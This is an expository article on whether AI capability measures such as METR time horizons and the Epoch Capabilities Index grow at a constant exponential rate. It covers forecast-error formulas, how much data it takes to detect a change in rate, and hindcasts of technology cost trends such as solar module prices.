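# Does AI progress grow at a constant exponential rate? Evidence and uncertainty about growth rates in AI forecasts

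## What an exponential forecast assumes

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Several measures of artificial intelligence have grown roughly in this way: the computing power that developers use to train a model, the efficiency of their training methods, and the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Many forecasters extend the past trend in one of these measures to estimate when it will reach a particular level, such as the ability to do a year's work unaided. The estimate depends on the starting level, the growth rate, and the assumption that the rate will stay constant until that date. Most of the disagreement is about whether it will.

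### Growth rate, doubling time and the logarithmic plot

The formula for constant exponential growth is

y = y0·exp(gt)

where y0 is the level at the start, t is the time in years and g is the growth rate, which some authors call the exponent. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives ln y = ln y0 + gt, the equation of a straight line with slope g. For this reason forecasters usually draw such trends on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications and the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Constant exponential growth is a straight line on that axis, and any bend in the line is a change in the growth rate.

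The doubling time is ln 2 divided by g, or about 0.693/g. A doubling time of seven months corresponds to a growth rate of 1.19 per year and multiplies the quantity by 3.3 each year. A doubling time of four months corresponds to a growth rate of 2.08 per year and multiplies it by 8. The growth rate of a product of two quantities is the sum of their growth rates, which will be useful below.

### The quantities that forecasters extend

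Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts the total at about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training data, measured in word fragments. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion word fragments would take about 6 × 10^23 operations. If developers double both N and D every year, compute quadruples every year.

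Better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations, and effective compute accounts for this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines it as the training compute a developer would need to reach a given performance without the algorithmic improvements. It therefore equals training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), from OpenAI, gave an early estimate that effective compute for the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Raw compute grew 300,000-fold over those years, so better algorithms account for the remaining factor of 25.

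The efficiency gain is harder to measure than the operation count, because it depends on the chosen measure of performance and sometimes on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) accounts for the size of the run by treating the gain as a function of compute, f(C), so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives an example from that paper. A modern Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The two factors in effective compute therefore do not always grow independently, since a developer who kept the same Transformer and bought more compute would record a rising efficiency gain.

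Compute is an input. For capability itself, the measure that forecasters extend most often is the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced at the research organisation METR. Skilled professionals first complete a set of tasks against the clock, and their typical successful time becomes the length of each task. An AI system then attempts every task several times. The researchers fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the system's chance of success, which is high on short tasks and low on long ones, and read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The formula is

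p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

where t is here the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half. This logistic curve describes one system at one moment, and implies nothing about whether progress over the years will level off.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes by this measure. METR's running page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, puts GPT-5's at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. These figures refer to human working time, and the AI system usually finishes several times faster. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even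 chance on every two-hour task. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does without human working times. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests with a score between 0 and 1. Single benchmarks do not last long as yardsticks, since models soon score near the top, so the index joins many of them into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They model each score as

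score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Fitting this to 1,324 scores from 179 models gave every model and every benchmark a place on one line. Adding a constant to every C and D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does stretching the scale and shrinking α to match. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and on that scale OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stood at 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. It would be meaningless to speak of the ECI doubling. What can be compared is its slope in one period with its slope in another.

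C occupies the place of ln h in the two formulas, so a point of ECI behaves like a step in the logarithm of the time horizon, and a straight line in either one counts as constant progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits the same linear model, y = a + bt, to ECI points and to the log of the horizon. The correspondence holds up fairly well in the data. Ho and colleagues found that a linear relation between C and the log horizon accounts for 85% of the variation. When the ECI launched, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's horizon, though this ratio won't necessarily hold.

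### Four shapes that can look alike

A constant exponential is the straight line described above. Superexponential growth has a rate that itself rises. Suppose that the first doubling takes T months and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to 10T however many there are, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite span:

y = y0·(1 − t/(10T))^(−6.6)

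with t in months. (The 6.6 is ln 2 divided by −ln 0.9.) On a logarithmic plot the line bends upward and becomes vertical at t = 10T. A milder version is ln y = a + b·exp(ct), with b and c positive, which bends upward without ever becoming vertical; when c is small it is very hard to tell from a straight line. Kwa and colleagues give one reason to take the vertical kind seriously. A system that could do every task a human expert can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, so if anyone builds one, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

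A logistic curve in time levels off at a ceiling K:

y = K/(1 + exp(−g(t − m)))

where m is the date at which y reaches half the ceiling. Its growth rate at any moment is g(1 − y/K). At a tenth of the ceiling the curve has lost only a tenth of its original rate, so on a logarithmic plot it stays nearly straight for a long time, then flattens to a horizontal line.

The last shape is a trend with a break at some date τ:

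ln y = ln y0 + g1·t up to τ, and ln y0 + g1·τ + g2·(t − τ) afterwards

On a logarithmic plot, this appears as two straight lines with different slopes, sometimes with a jump between them. In the ECI, for example, Epoch AI fitted one line to older models and another to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and first appeared in September 2024. Each line was fitted only to models that set a new record on release. The records rose by 6 points a year among older models and by 14 points a year among reasoning models. At 5 points per doubling, those slopes would correspond to doubling times of 10 months and a little over 4 months.

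The table shows all four shapes, each starting from a time horizon of one hour and growing at first at close to one doubling every seven months. The parameters are illustrative.

| Shape | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant exponential | 3.3 hours | 10.8 hours | 380 hours |
| Superexponential, each doubling 10% shorter | 3.4 hours | 15.8 hours | about 360,000 hours |
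| Logistic, ceiling at 100 hours | 3.2 hours | 9.8 hours | 79 hours |
| Break after 2 years, to a four-month doubling time | 3.3 hours | 10.8 hours | about 5,500 hours |

The four forecasts differ by less than 10% after one year, which is well within the error on any single model's horizon, but after five years the largest is several thousand times the smallest.

Real data can also fit either an exponential or a logistic curve. Kwa and colleagues considered a logistic curve in March 2025 but set it aside because, without any sign of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible" to predict a plateau. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted one to METR's results for 15 leading models and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025, while conceding that data alone cannot exclude either shape. A logistic curve can double only once more after its midpoint. The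 ECI record rose from 147.5 in June 2025 to 162.5 a year later, or about three doublings at 5 points per doubling. ECI is a different measure and the conversion is rough, but this rise fits badly with a ceiling only one doubling away.

### From one-hour tasks to a working year

Suppose AI systems now have a time horizon of one hour, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach 2,000 hours, about one working year. That requires about 11 doublings, since 2^11 is 2,048. They would take 6.4 years at seven months each, METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025, or 3.7 years at four months each. Several later estimates are close to the faster rate. For example, *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026), a forum post on METR's revised data, estimates that the horizon grows about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months.

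METR warns that its current tasks don't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is only four doublings from the start of this path. The other seven doublings are extrapolation beyond what anyone has measured well.

An error in the measured level shifts the date by a fixed amount. If the true horizon today is half an hour, the forecast needs one more doubling, which adds seven months at the slower rate. The error could be larger. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix problems in METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who normally maintain it. A horizon measured in maintainers' hours could therefore be 5 to 18 times shorter. Even a factor of 18 adds 4.2 doublings, or 2.4 years, which is slightly less than the gap between the two dates above.

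An error in the estimated growth rate changes the length of every doubling, so the error in the forecast date grows with the number of doublings. In METR's example, the time horizon grows from 39 minutes to one working month (167 hours). Halving the starting horizon delays the arrival date by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long delays it by 4.8 years. METR's fit gave a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days for the doubling time. Over the 11 doublings in the working-year example, that interval alone gives arrival times ranging from 5.1 to 7.5 years.

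More data on the past would narrow that interval but do much less to reduce uncertainty about whether the rate will change later. For instance, developers may run short of compute, or AI systems may take over part of AI research. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty about the future to such changes and to whether their tasks resemble real work, but their interval includes neither. Other published ranges also leave out changes in the rate. Epoch AI extends the ECI trend for reasoning models to 1 January 2027 and gets 170 points, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. This interval accounts for measurement error, error in the slope and the scatter of models around the line, but it assumes that the trend stays linear.

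The remaining uncertainty is about the formula itself. With the illustrative parameters in the table, the superexponential curve reaches 2,000 hours in 4.0 years and the trend with a break reaches it in 4.5, while the logistic curve never does. A forecaster who cannot choose between shapes can assign a probability to each. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, the basis for a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, does this for the time horizon. One of its two forecasters gave 45% to constant exponential growth and 45% to superexponential growth. The other gave them 50% and 40%, and both gave 10% to growth slower than exponential. These probabilities exclude any speed-up from AI systems doing AI research.

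## How uncertainty about a growth rate spreads through a forecast

An error in the estimated growth rate matters more the further ahead a forecast reaches. If the estimate is 2 doublings a year and the true rate is 2.2, the forecast is 0.2 doublings too low after one year. After ten years it is 2 doublings too low, so the true level is four times the forecast. How quickly the likely error grows depends on how progress deviates from its trend, and three common assumptions about these deviations lead to different formulas. In these formulas, τ is no longer the date of a break but the forecast distance, which is the number of years from the last observation to the date being forecast. All errors are in the logarithm of the quantity.

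### A fixed line with an estimated slope

The simplest assumption is that the logarithm follows a fixed straight line, and that each observation falls a random distance above or below it. How far one model falls from the line then doesn't help predict how far the next one will. If the true slope is g and the forecaster's estimate is ĝ, misestimating the slope adds τ(g − ĝ) to the forecast error at distance τ. The standard deviation of this part is τ times the standard error of ĝ, so it grows in proportion to the distance.

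The slope is only one source of error. For n observations a year apart, scattered around the line with standard deviation σ, Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, give the approximate formula

variance = σ²(1 + 4/n + 12τ/n² + 12τ²/n³)

The 1 is the scatter of the future observation, 4/n is the error in the fitted line's height where the data end, and the last term is the error in its slope. The third term appears because those two errors are correlated, since a line that is too steep is usually also too high at its right-hand end. With many observations, the first term dominates for a long time, so the forecast stays almost as accurate as a single measurement.

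Cook (2025) points out in *Trying to fit exponential data* that if the error in the logarithm grows in proportion to τ, the error in the quantity itself grows exponentially. An error of one doubling makes the forecast wrong by a factor of 2, and an error of five doublings makes it wrong by a factor of 32.

### Shocks that last

Some disturbances have lasting effects. A better training method improves every later model, and a long chip shortage can set back a whole series of releases. A random walk with drift describes this case, with the logarithm moving each year by an average step g plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. Each shock carries over into all later years.

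The forecaster estimates g as the average of the last m yearly steps. That average equals the last level minus the first, divided by m, so the observations in between have no effect on it. The forecast error then has two parts:

error = τ(g − ĝ) + the sum of the next τ shocks

The average of m shocks has variance σ²/m, so the first part has variance σ²τ²/m. The second part has variance σ²τ, since the variances of independent shocks add. The past shocks behind the first part are independent of the future shocks in the second, and the total is

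variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derive this formula and test it against the record of 53 technologies, as the next section describes. The term τ would remain even if the forecaster knew the growth rate perfectly. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so each contributes half the variance when a forecast extends as far into the future as its data extend into the past.

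The forecaster must also estimate σ. Farmer and Lafond show that the errors then follow Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution it replaces. With m past steps, estimating σ also multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated variance, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five steps and about 1.3 for ten.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) finds the same variance for forecasts that predict a product's cost from the total number of units made so far, if that total grows at a constant rate. Forecasting from an input that grows steadily is therefore no more accurate than forecasting from time alone.

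*The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals* (Sampson, 1991) compares the fixed line with the random walk. When the parameters are known, the forecast variance stays bounded for the line and grows in proportion to the forecast distance τ for the random walk. When the parameters are estimated, it grows with τ² for both. Clements and Hendry add that the two behave alike only if the amount of past data is fixed. If it grows with τ, the random walk becomes far less predictable than the line.

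The choice between a fixed trend line and a random walk also affects how accurate a reported margin of error is. Clements and Hendry simulated random walks of 100 periods that grew by 2.5% a period with shocks of 5%, then fitted straight lines by ordinary regression. The regressions reported a standard error of 0.043 percentage points for the growth rate, but the estimates varied by 0.515 points across the simulated series, 12 times as much. A lasting shock shifts all the later observations, but the standard error is calculated as if each were independent evidence. When the data followed a fixed line and the analyst assumed a random walk, the reported error was about ten times too large.

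A short series is seldom enough to tell whether shocks last or the series returns to a fixed trend line. Epoch AI's interval for the ECI at the start of 2027 is based on a fixed line, so it is too narrow if shocks to the ECI last.

### A growth rate that wanders

Under both assumptions so far, there is one true growth rate to find. Suppose instead that the rate itself follows a random walk, changing each year by a shock with standard deviation q. A change in the rate today affects all τ years of the forecast, while a change s years from now affects only the remaining τ − s years. Each contributes variance q²(τ − s)², and adding these up from s = 0 to s = τ gives an extra term of

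q²τ³/3

This term is small at first but eventually outgrows every term in the other two formulas. A wandering rate also makes the past average a worse guide to today's rate, because an average over m years includes older rates. The gap between that average and today's rate has a variance of about q²m/3, which adds about q²mτ²/3 to the forecast's variance.

More history therefore helps only up to a point. A longer record averages out more of the ordinary shocks, but it also includes more years when the growth rate was different. The two effects balance when the record is m = 1.73σ/q years long. With yearly shocks of σ = 0.5 doublings and a rate that shifts by q = 0.2 doublings per year each year, the best record length is a little over four years.

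The table gives the standard deviation of the forecast, in doublings, from ten years of data under each assumption. It uses σ = 0.5 and q = 0.2. Here σ is the scatter around the line in the first row and the size of a yearly shock in the others. The last row includes both additions for the wandering rate. All the values are illustrative.

| Assumption | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
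|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Random walk with drift | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Wandering growth rate | 0.6 | 2.6 | 5.6 |

Ten years ahead, one standard deviation is a factor of 2 in the first row, nearly 5 in the second and about 50 in the third. One year ahead, the rows are almost the same, so a forecaster could make several good short forecasts without learning which row applies. Koop, Osiewalski and Steel's *Bayesian Long-Run Prediction in Time Series Models* shows a related problem with prior probabilities. Priors that lead to nearly the same conclusions about past data can lead to very different predictions.

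The third case also arises in national economic statistics. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction*, construct forecast ranges that remain valid when average growth drifts, and use them to forecast American income, productivity, population and other series over 10 to 75 years. The record of AI capability is much shorter, which makes q very hard to estimate. In practice, forecasters have to assume a value for q, and setting it to zero is also an assumption.

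### Why the average forecast accelerates

Suppose growth is constant but its rate is unknown, and a forecaster gives even odds to 2 and 3 doublings a year. After one year the quantity has multiplied by 4 or 8, which averages 6. After two years it has multiplied by 16 or 64, which averages 40. The average therefore grows 6-fold in the first year, 6.7-fold in the second, and 7.9-fold in the sixth. Its growth speeds up, even though each path grows at a constant rate, because the faster path makes up more and more of the average. Over time, the average's growth approaches the faster path's rate of 8-fold a year.

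The general result uses a normal distribution for the growth rate g, with mean μ and standard deviation s, both in natural logarithms per year. Half the possible rates lie below μ, so the median path is exp(μτ) times the starting level, an ordinary constant exponential. For the mean, gτ is normal with mean μτ and variance s²τ². The average of exp(X) for a normal X is exp(mean + half the variance), which gives

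mean = y0·exp(μτ + s²τ²/2)

The growth rate of this mean is μ + s²τ, which rises every year because g is uncertain. The rise never stops, because a normal distribution puts no upper limit on g. Lasting shocks like those in the random walk also raise the mean, but they add only a constant σ²/2 to its growth rate.

If the growth rate averages 2.5 doublings a year with a standard deviation of 0.5, μ is 1.73 and s is 0.35. After four years, the median has grown by a factor of 1,024 and the mean by a factor of about 2,680. The mean is growing at 3.2 doublings a year after four years and at 4.2 after ten.

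Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, found the opposite effect in cost-benefit analysis, where economists reduce the value of future benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. He asked 2,160 economists what that percentage should be. Averaging over their answers gave an effective rate that falls significantly over time, even if each economist believes in a constant one. The effective rate falls because discounted values shrink with delay, and those discounted at the lowest rate shrink most slowly and come to dominate the average.

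An upward bend in the average of many forecasts is therefore not evidence that any forecaster expects acceleration. Farmer and Lafond avoid this problem by forecasting the median, which does not depend on an estimate of the variance. When σ is estimated, the error in the logarithm follows Student's t distribution, and the mean of the quantity is infinite at every forecast horizon. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI progress beyond human level, warns that under exponential or faster growth "uncertainty margins rapidly explode", so that even the median may be of little use for decisions. A range, or the probability of passing a given level by a given date, is more informative.

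### From growth rates to arrival dates

If a target level is L doublings away and the rate is g doublings a year, the quantity reaches it after

T = L/g

years. Division turns a symmetric uncertainty about the rate into a lopsided one about the date. Take ten doublings and the same rate as before, 2.5 a year with a standard deviation of 0.5. The median arrival time is 10/2.5 = 4.0 years. The middle 90% of rates runs from 1.68 to 3.32 doublings a year, so the 90% range for the arrival time runs from about 3.0 to 6.0 years. The late end is twice as far from the median as the early end.

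The skew increases quickly with uncertainty about the growth rate. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the median is still 4.0 years, but the 90% range is 2.4 to 11.7 years. At rates close to zero, the arrival is decades away, and at zero or below, the arrival never happens. Strictly speaking, the average arrival time is undefined when rates are normally distributed, although in the first example the chance of a rate at or below zero is only about 3 in 10 million.

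The same uncertainty about g therefore makes the mean level reach a target earlier than the median level does, and makes the mean arrival time later than the median arrival time. In the first example, where the target is a 1,024-fold increase, both medians give 4.0 years. The mean level reaches the target after about 3.6 years, because fast paths dominate that average. The mean arrival time is about 4.2 years if rates near zero are left out, because slow paths dominate it.

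The skew also depends on whether the forecaster puts a symmetric range on the doubling time or on the growth rate. Arrival time is proportional to the doubling time, so a symmetric range for the doubling time gives a symmetric range for the date. METR's interval of 171 to 249 days is roughly symmetric around seven months, which is why the arrival range of 5.1 to 7.5 years in the working-year example has no long late tail. Expressing the same uncertainty as a symmetric range of growth rates would make the late end of the forecast later. The difference is small when the range is narrow but can be years when it is wide.

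### Doublings that shrink without end

The arrival formula changes if the growth rate rises on the way, as on the superexponential curve whose doublings each take 10% less time than the last. Let D be the length of the first doubling and S the total time for the whole infinite series. Everything after the first doubling is a copy of the series with each time multiplied by 0.9, so

S = D + 0.9S, and therefore S = 10D

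If the first doubling takes time D and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the first n doublings take 10D(1 − 0.9^n) in total. If D is seven months, ten doublings take 46 months, compared with 70 at a constant rate, and fifty take just under 70 months. The 101st doubling would last about eight minutes. AI 2027's forecast uses shrinking doubling times, as a later section explains.

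The formula stops having a value at the date 10D, and it stops being believable well before then. No developer could supply infinite training compute. An infinite time horizon is conceivable, but a system could reach it without being infinitely capable, because it would only have exceeded what the scale can measure. Genewein and colleagues say that when growth in natural systems heads towards infinity in finite time, frictions usually slow it far earlier and turn the curve into an S. They add that nobody knows where those frictions would begin for AI systems that automate AI research.

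The end date also depends heavily on how much shorter each doubling is than the last. If the first doubling takes seven months, the end date is 11.7 years away when each doubling is 5% shorter, 5.8 years away at 10% and 3.9 years away at 15%. A forecaster has to estimate this percentage from the curvature of the data, which takes more data than estimating a slope. Giving even a 1% probability to such a curve makes the mean forecast infinite from the curve's end date onward, but barely changes the median.

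### How much data it takes to notice a new rate

Suppose progress switches from a seven-month doubling time to a four-month one. The rate rises from 1.71 to 3.00 doublings a year, a difference of 1.29. Over the next year developers release eight models at even intervals, and each lies above or below the new trend by a random amount with a standard deviation of half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4. The standard error of a slope fitted to these releases is

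σ/√Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is the date of each release in years and t̄ is the average date. For eight evenly spaced dates the sum is 0.857, and the standard error is 0.5/0.926, or 0.54 doublings a year. If the fitted slope happened to be exactly right, its 95% interval would run from 1.9 to 4.1 doublings a year, or doubling times between about three and six months.

The change from the old rate is 2.4 standard errors. If the analyst knows the old rate and the size of the scatter exactly, a standard test at the 5% level detects the change about two times in three. The chance drops to about one half if the analyst must estimate the scatter from the same eight releases, and to about 40% if the scatter is known but the old rate, like the new one, is estimated from only eight releases in one year. Even with both known exactly, the test would detect a smaller change, from seven months to five and a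 half, only about one time in seven. A year of data without a significant break is therefore weak evidence that the rate has stayed constant.

Waiting longer improves the estimate more than having more releases does. Sixteen releases within one year would reduce the standard error of the growth rate to 0.41, while sixteen spread over two years would reduce it to 0.20, making the change easy to detect. These figures assume that progress follows a fixed trend line. If shocks to progress persist, with a standard deviation of half a doubling a year, the standard error is 0.50 after one year and 0.35 after two, however many models are released.

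A one-off improvement can also look like faster growth. If it raises each of the last four of the eight models by one doubling, the fitted slope rises by 1.33 doublings a year, slightly more than the difference between the two rates. The underlying growth rate has not changed, so a forecaster who extended the steeper line would soon predict far too much progress.

These calculations also assume that the analyst chose the date of the break before seeing the data. People often look at the plot first and test for a break where the points seem to turn upward. Random scatter produces apparent turns even in a straight trend, and choosing the date from the plot selects the most striking one. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

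A threshold of 2.8 standard errors instead of 2.0 safely compensates for testing ten candidate dates, but it cuts the chance of detecting the four-month trend from two in three to one in three, even when the old rate and the scatter are known. The analyst can instead take the date from an outside event, such as the release of the first reasoning models in September 2024, provided they did not pick the event because the trend seemed to bend there. The cleanest test is to name the date and the new rate first, then use only models released afterwards.

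## Tests of constant rates across many past technologies

A random walk with drift implies a formula for how fast forecast errors should grow. Researchers can test it with hindcasts, which use only the earlier part of a technology's record to forecast the later part. Most records are too short to give a conclusive test on their own, so researchers at Oxford and the Santa Fe Institute ran hindcasts on more than 50 technologies at once. Nearly all their data are costs adjusted for inflation, so progress appears as a fall. In this section, a rate of 0.10 means that the natural logarithm of the cost falls by 0.10 a year, so the cost itself falls by about 9.5% a year.

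### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with yearly records for 66 products, mostly from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. The products range from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer, aluminium and polystyrene. Thirteen showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record. Among these were crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose at a rate of 0.13 a year. Farmer and Lafond dropped the thirteen and kept 53. The rates of those that remained differ enormously:

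| Technology | Years of data | Rate of cost decline per year | Time for cost to halve | Typical yearly shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 0.84 | 10 months | 0.83 |
| Transistors | 38 | 0.50 | 1.4 years | 0.24 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 0.10 | 7 years | 0.15 |
| Danish wind turbines | 20 | 0.04 | 17 years | 0.05 |
| Milk (US) | 79 | 0.02 | 35 years | 0.02 |

The last column is the standard deviation of the yearly changes around their average. It rises with the rate of improvement, roughly as 0.02 + 0.76 × rate, and this line accounts for 87% of its variation between technologies. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect this pattern. They suggest that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations, or that investors in technology may trade off risk against return.

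For each hindcast, they picked a past year, averaged the five most recent yearly changes in cost, and projected the latest cost forward at that average rate. They repeated this for every possible starting year and up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. They chose a short window to get many tests, and didn't expect it to give the best forecasts.

Forecast errors are much larger for DNA sequencing than for milk. To put them on the same scale, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's estimated yearly shock and by the square root of τ + τ²/m, which is how the random walk model predicts errors will grow. If the model is right, the rescaled errors for all technologies and forecast distances should follow the same Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom.

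The errors did grow with distance at about the predicted pace, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted throughout. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation, which here means that an unusually good year tends to precede another good year. In their corrected model, the change in the logarithm of cost in year t is

μ + v(t) + θ·v(t − 1)

where μ is the average change, v(t) is the new shock in that year and θ is the share of last year's shock that arrives a year late. Each shock eventually moves the cost by (1 + θ) times its initial size. Over long distances this multiplies the squared error by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is 1.9 when θ is 0.63, the value that matched the errors best. With this correction the rescaled errors fall close to the single curve. When Farmer and Lafond simulated the corrected model, 16% to 21% of the simulations strayed at least as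 far from the curve as the real data did, so the data give no reason to reject it.

The fit makes the correction look more secure than it is, because they chose θ to match the errors. When they estimated θ separately for each technology and averaged the results, they got only 0.25, which is inconsistent with the errors. Lafond and colleagues had similar trouble in a later study, where the best value changed with the length of the window and how far ahead they forecast. They took this as a sign that the process changes over time or that the model is wrong in some respect. Drifting growth rates could therefore cause some of the extra error.

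Farmer and Lafond also tested for drift more directly, by lengthening the window from 4 years to 16 to see whether older data made the forecasts worse. The errors kept shrinking about as much as they would if the rate were constant. This is probably the study's best evidence that average rates are stable, but rates could still change a good deal. By the formula in the previous section, the best window is 1.73 times the yearly shock divided by the yearly drift in the rate. If the best window is 16 years or more, the drift is at most about a ninth of the shock. For solar modules, that limit is 0.016 a year, which would typically add up to 0.05 over a decade, or half of solar's average rate.

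Several of the 53 records contain visible breaks, and Farmer and Lafond left them in, so the measured errors include their effect. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. In longer forecasts, costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than predicted, but few records are long enough to test this.

### The solar forecast and later prices

Farmer and Lafond then forecast the price of solar modules. They started from $0.82 per watt in 2013 and used 33 yearly changes, with a rate of 0.10, a yearly shock of 0.15 and θ at 0.63. The table gives their formula's median and 95% range for each of three years, in 2013 dollars, alongside approximate later prices.

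| Year | Median forecast | 95% range | Later price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.45 | $0.16 to $1.27 | about $0.34 |
| 2024 | $0.27 | $0.06 to $1.24 | about $0.19 to $0.24 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 | – |

The 2019 price, $0.38 in 2019 dollars, comes from Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity*. The 2024 range is a rougher estimate based on a blog post, Volewica's *PV panel prices just keep on sliding* (2026), which puts the 2024 price at 70% of the 2020 price and 0.2% of the 1975 price. One end of the range is 70% of the older chart's 2019 price, and the other is 0.2% of its 1976 price. The sources also differ in coverage, since Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) uses European benchmark prices from 2010 onwards.

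Both prices are a little below the median and well inside the range. The median forecast was fairly accurate, but this is very weak evidence that the rate stayed constant. If the rate had doubled in 2013, the median price in 2024 would have been $0.09, still inside the range. If prices had stopped falling, the 2024 price would have been $0.82, also inside the range. Lafond and colleagues used a longer solar record and estimated the rate at 0.12 instead of 0.10, a difference well within the uncertainty.

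A forecast for solar electricity has matched later costs less well. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from household systems. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. A constant rate of decline between those two forecasts gives about 3.5 cents in 2025. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, put the world average for large solar plants at 4.4 cents. Nagy and colleagues estimated that electricity from large plants costs about two-thirds as much as electricity from household systems, so the comparable household figure would be about 6.6 cents. Correcting for inflation would narrow the gap between this figure and the forecast.

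Dardour and colleagues also report that solar costs have begun to stabilise, and they expect slower declines up to 2035. Module prices fell steeply between 2022 and 2025 and then held steady into early 2026, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. One flat year is weak evidence that the rate of decline has changed, because the typical yearly shock to module prices is larger than the average yearly fall.

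Other energy forecasts have instead been too pessimistic. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 test that compared expert forecasts with extrapolations for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to predict slower cost declines than occurred.

### Progress with time or with production

Forecasters who extend a cost trend over time are using a general form of Moore's law, which originally described the number of transistors on a chip. The main alternative is Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture. The two formulas are

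Moore: cost = c0·exp(−μt)

Wright: cost = a·x^(−ω)

where μ is now the rate of decline, x is the total number of units made so far and ω measures how strongly cost responds to it. Under Moore's law, costs fall as the years pass, however much anyone produces. Under Wright's law they fall because producers gain experience, so a company or government could lower them sooner by producing more.

Nagy and colleagues tested six such formulas on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. At each date they fitted each formula to all the earlier data by ordinary regression and forecast the rest. Wright's law forecast best. Moore's law was nearly as accurate, and was worse mainly on forecasts many years ahead. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. One formula that combined time and production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they left it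 out of the final comparison.

The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially as well. Suppose total production is x = x0·exp(rt). Solving for time gives t = ln(x/x0)/r, and putting this into Moore's law gives

cost = c0·(x/x0)^(−μ/r)

This is Wright's law with ω = μ/r. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that separately estimated values of μ, r and ω closely fit this relation across their data. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimate μ at 0.12 and r at 0.32, so ω is 0.38 and the price falls by 23% with each doubling of total production. Total production growing at a rate of 0.32 doubles every 2.2 years, and a price falling at a rate of 0.12 also drops by 23% in that time.

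Uneven yearly production does little to separate the two laws, because a running total smooths out most of the variation. Yearly methanol production, for example, varied around its growth trend with a standard deviation of 0.081, while the figure for total production was only 0.004. A total that grows this smoothly is almost impossible to distinguish from the passage of time.

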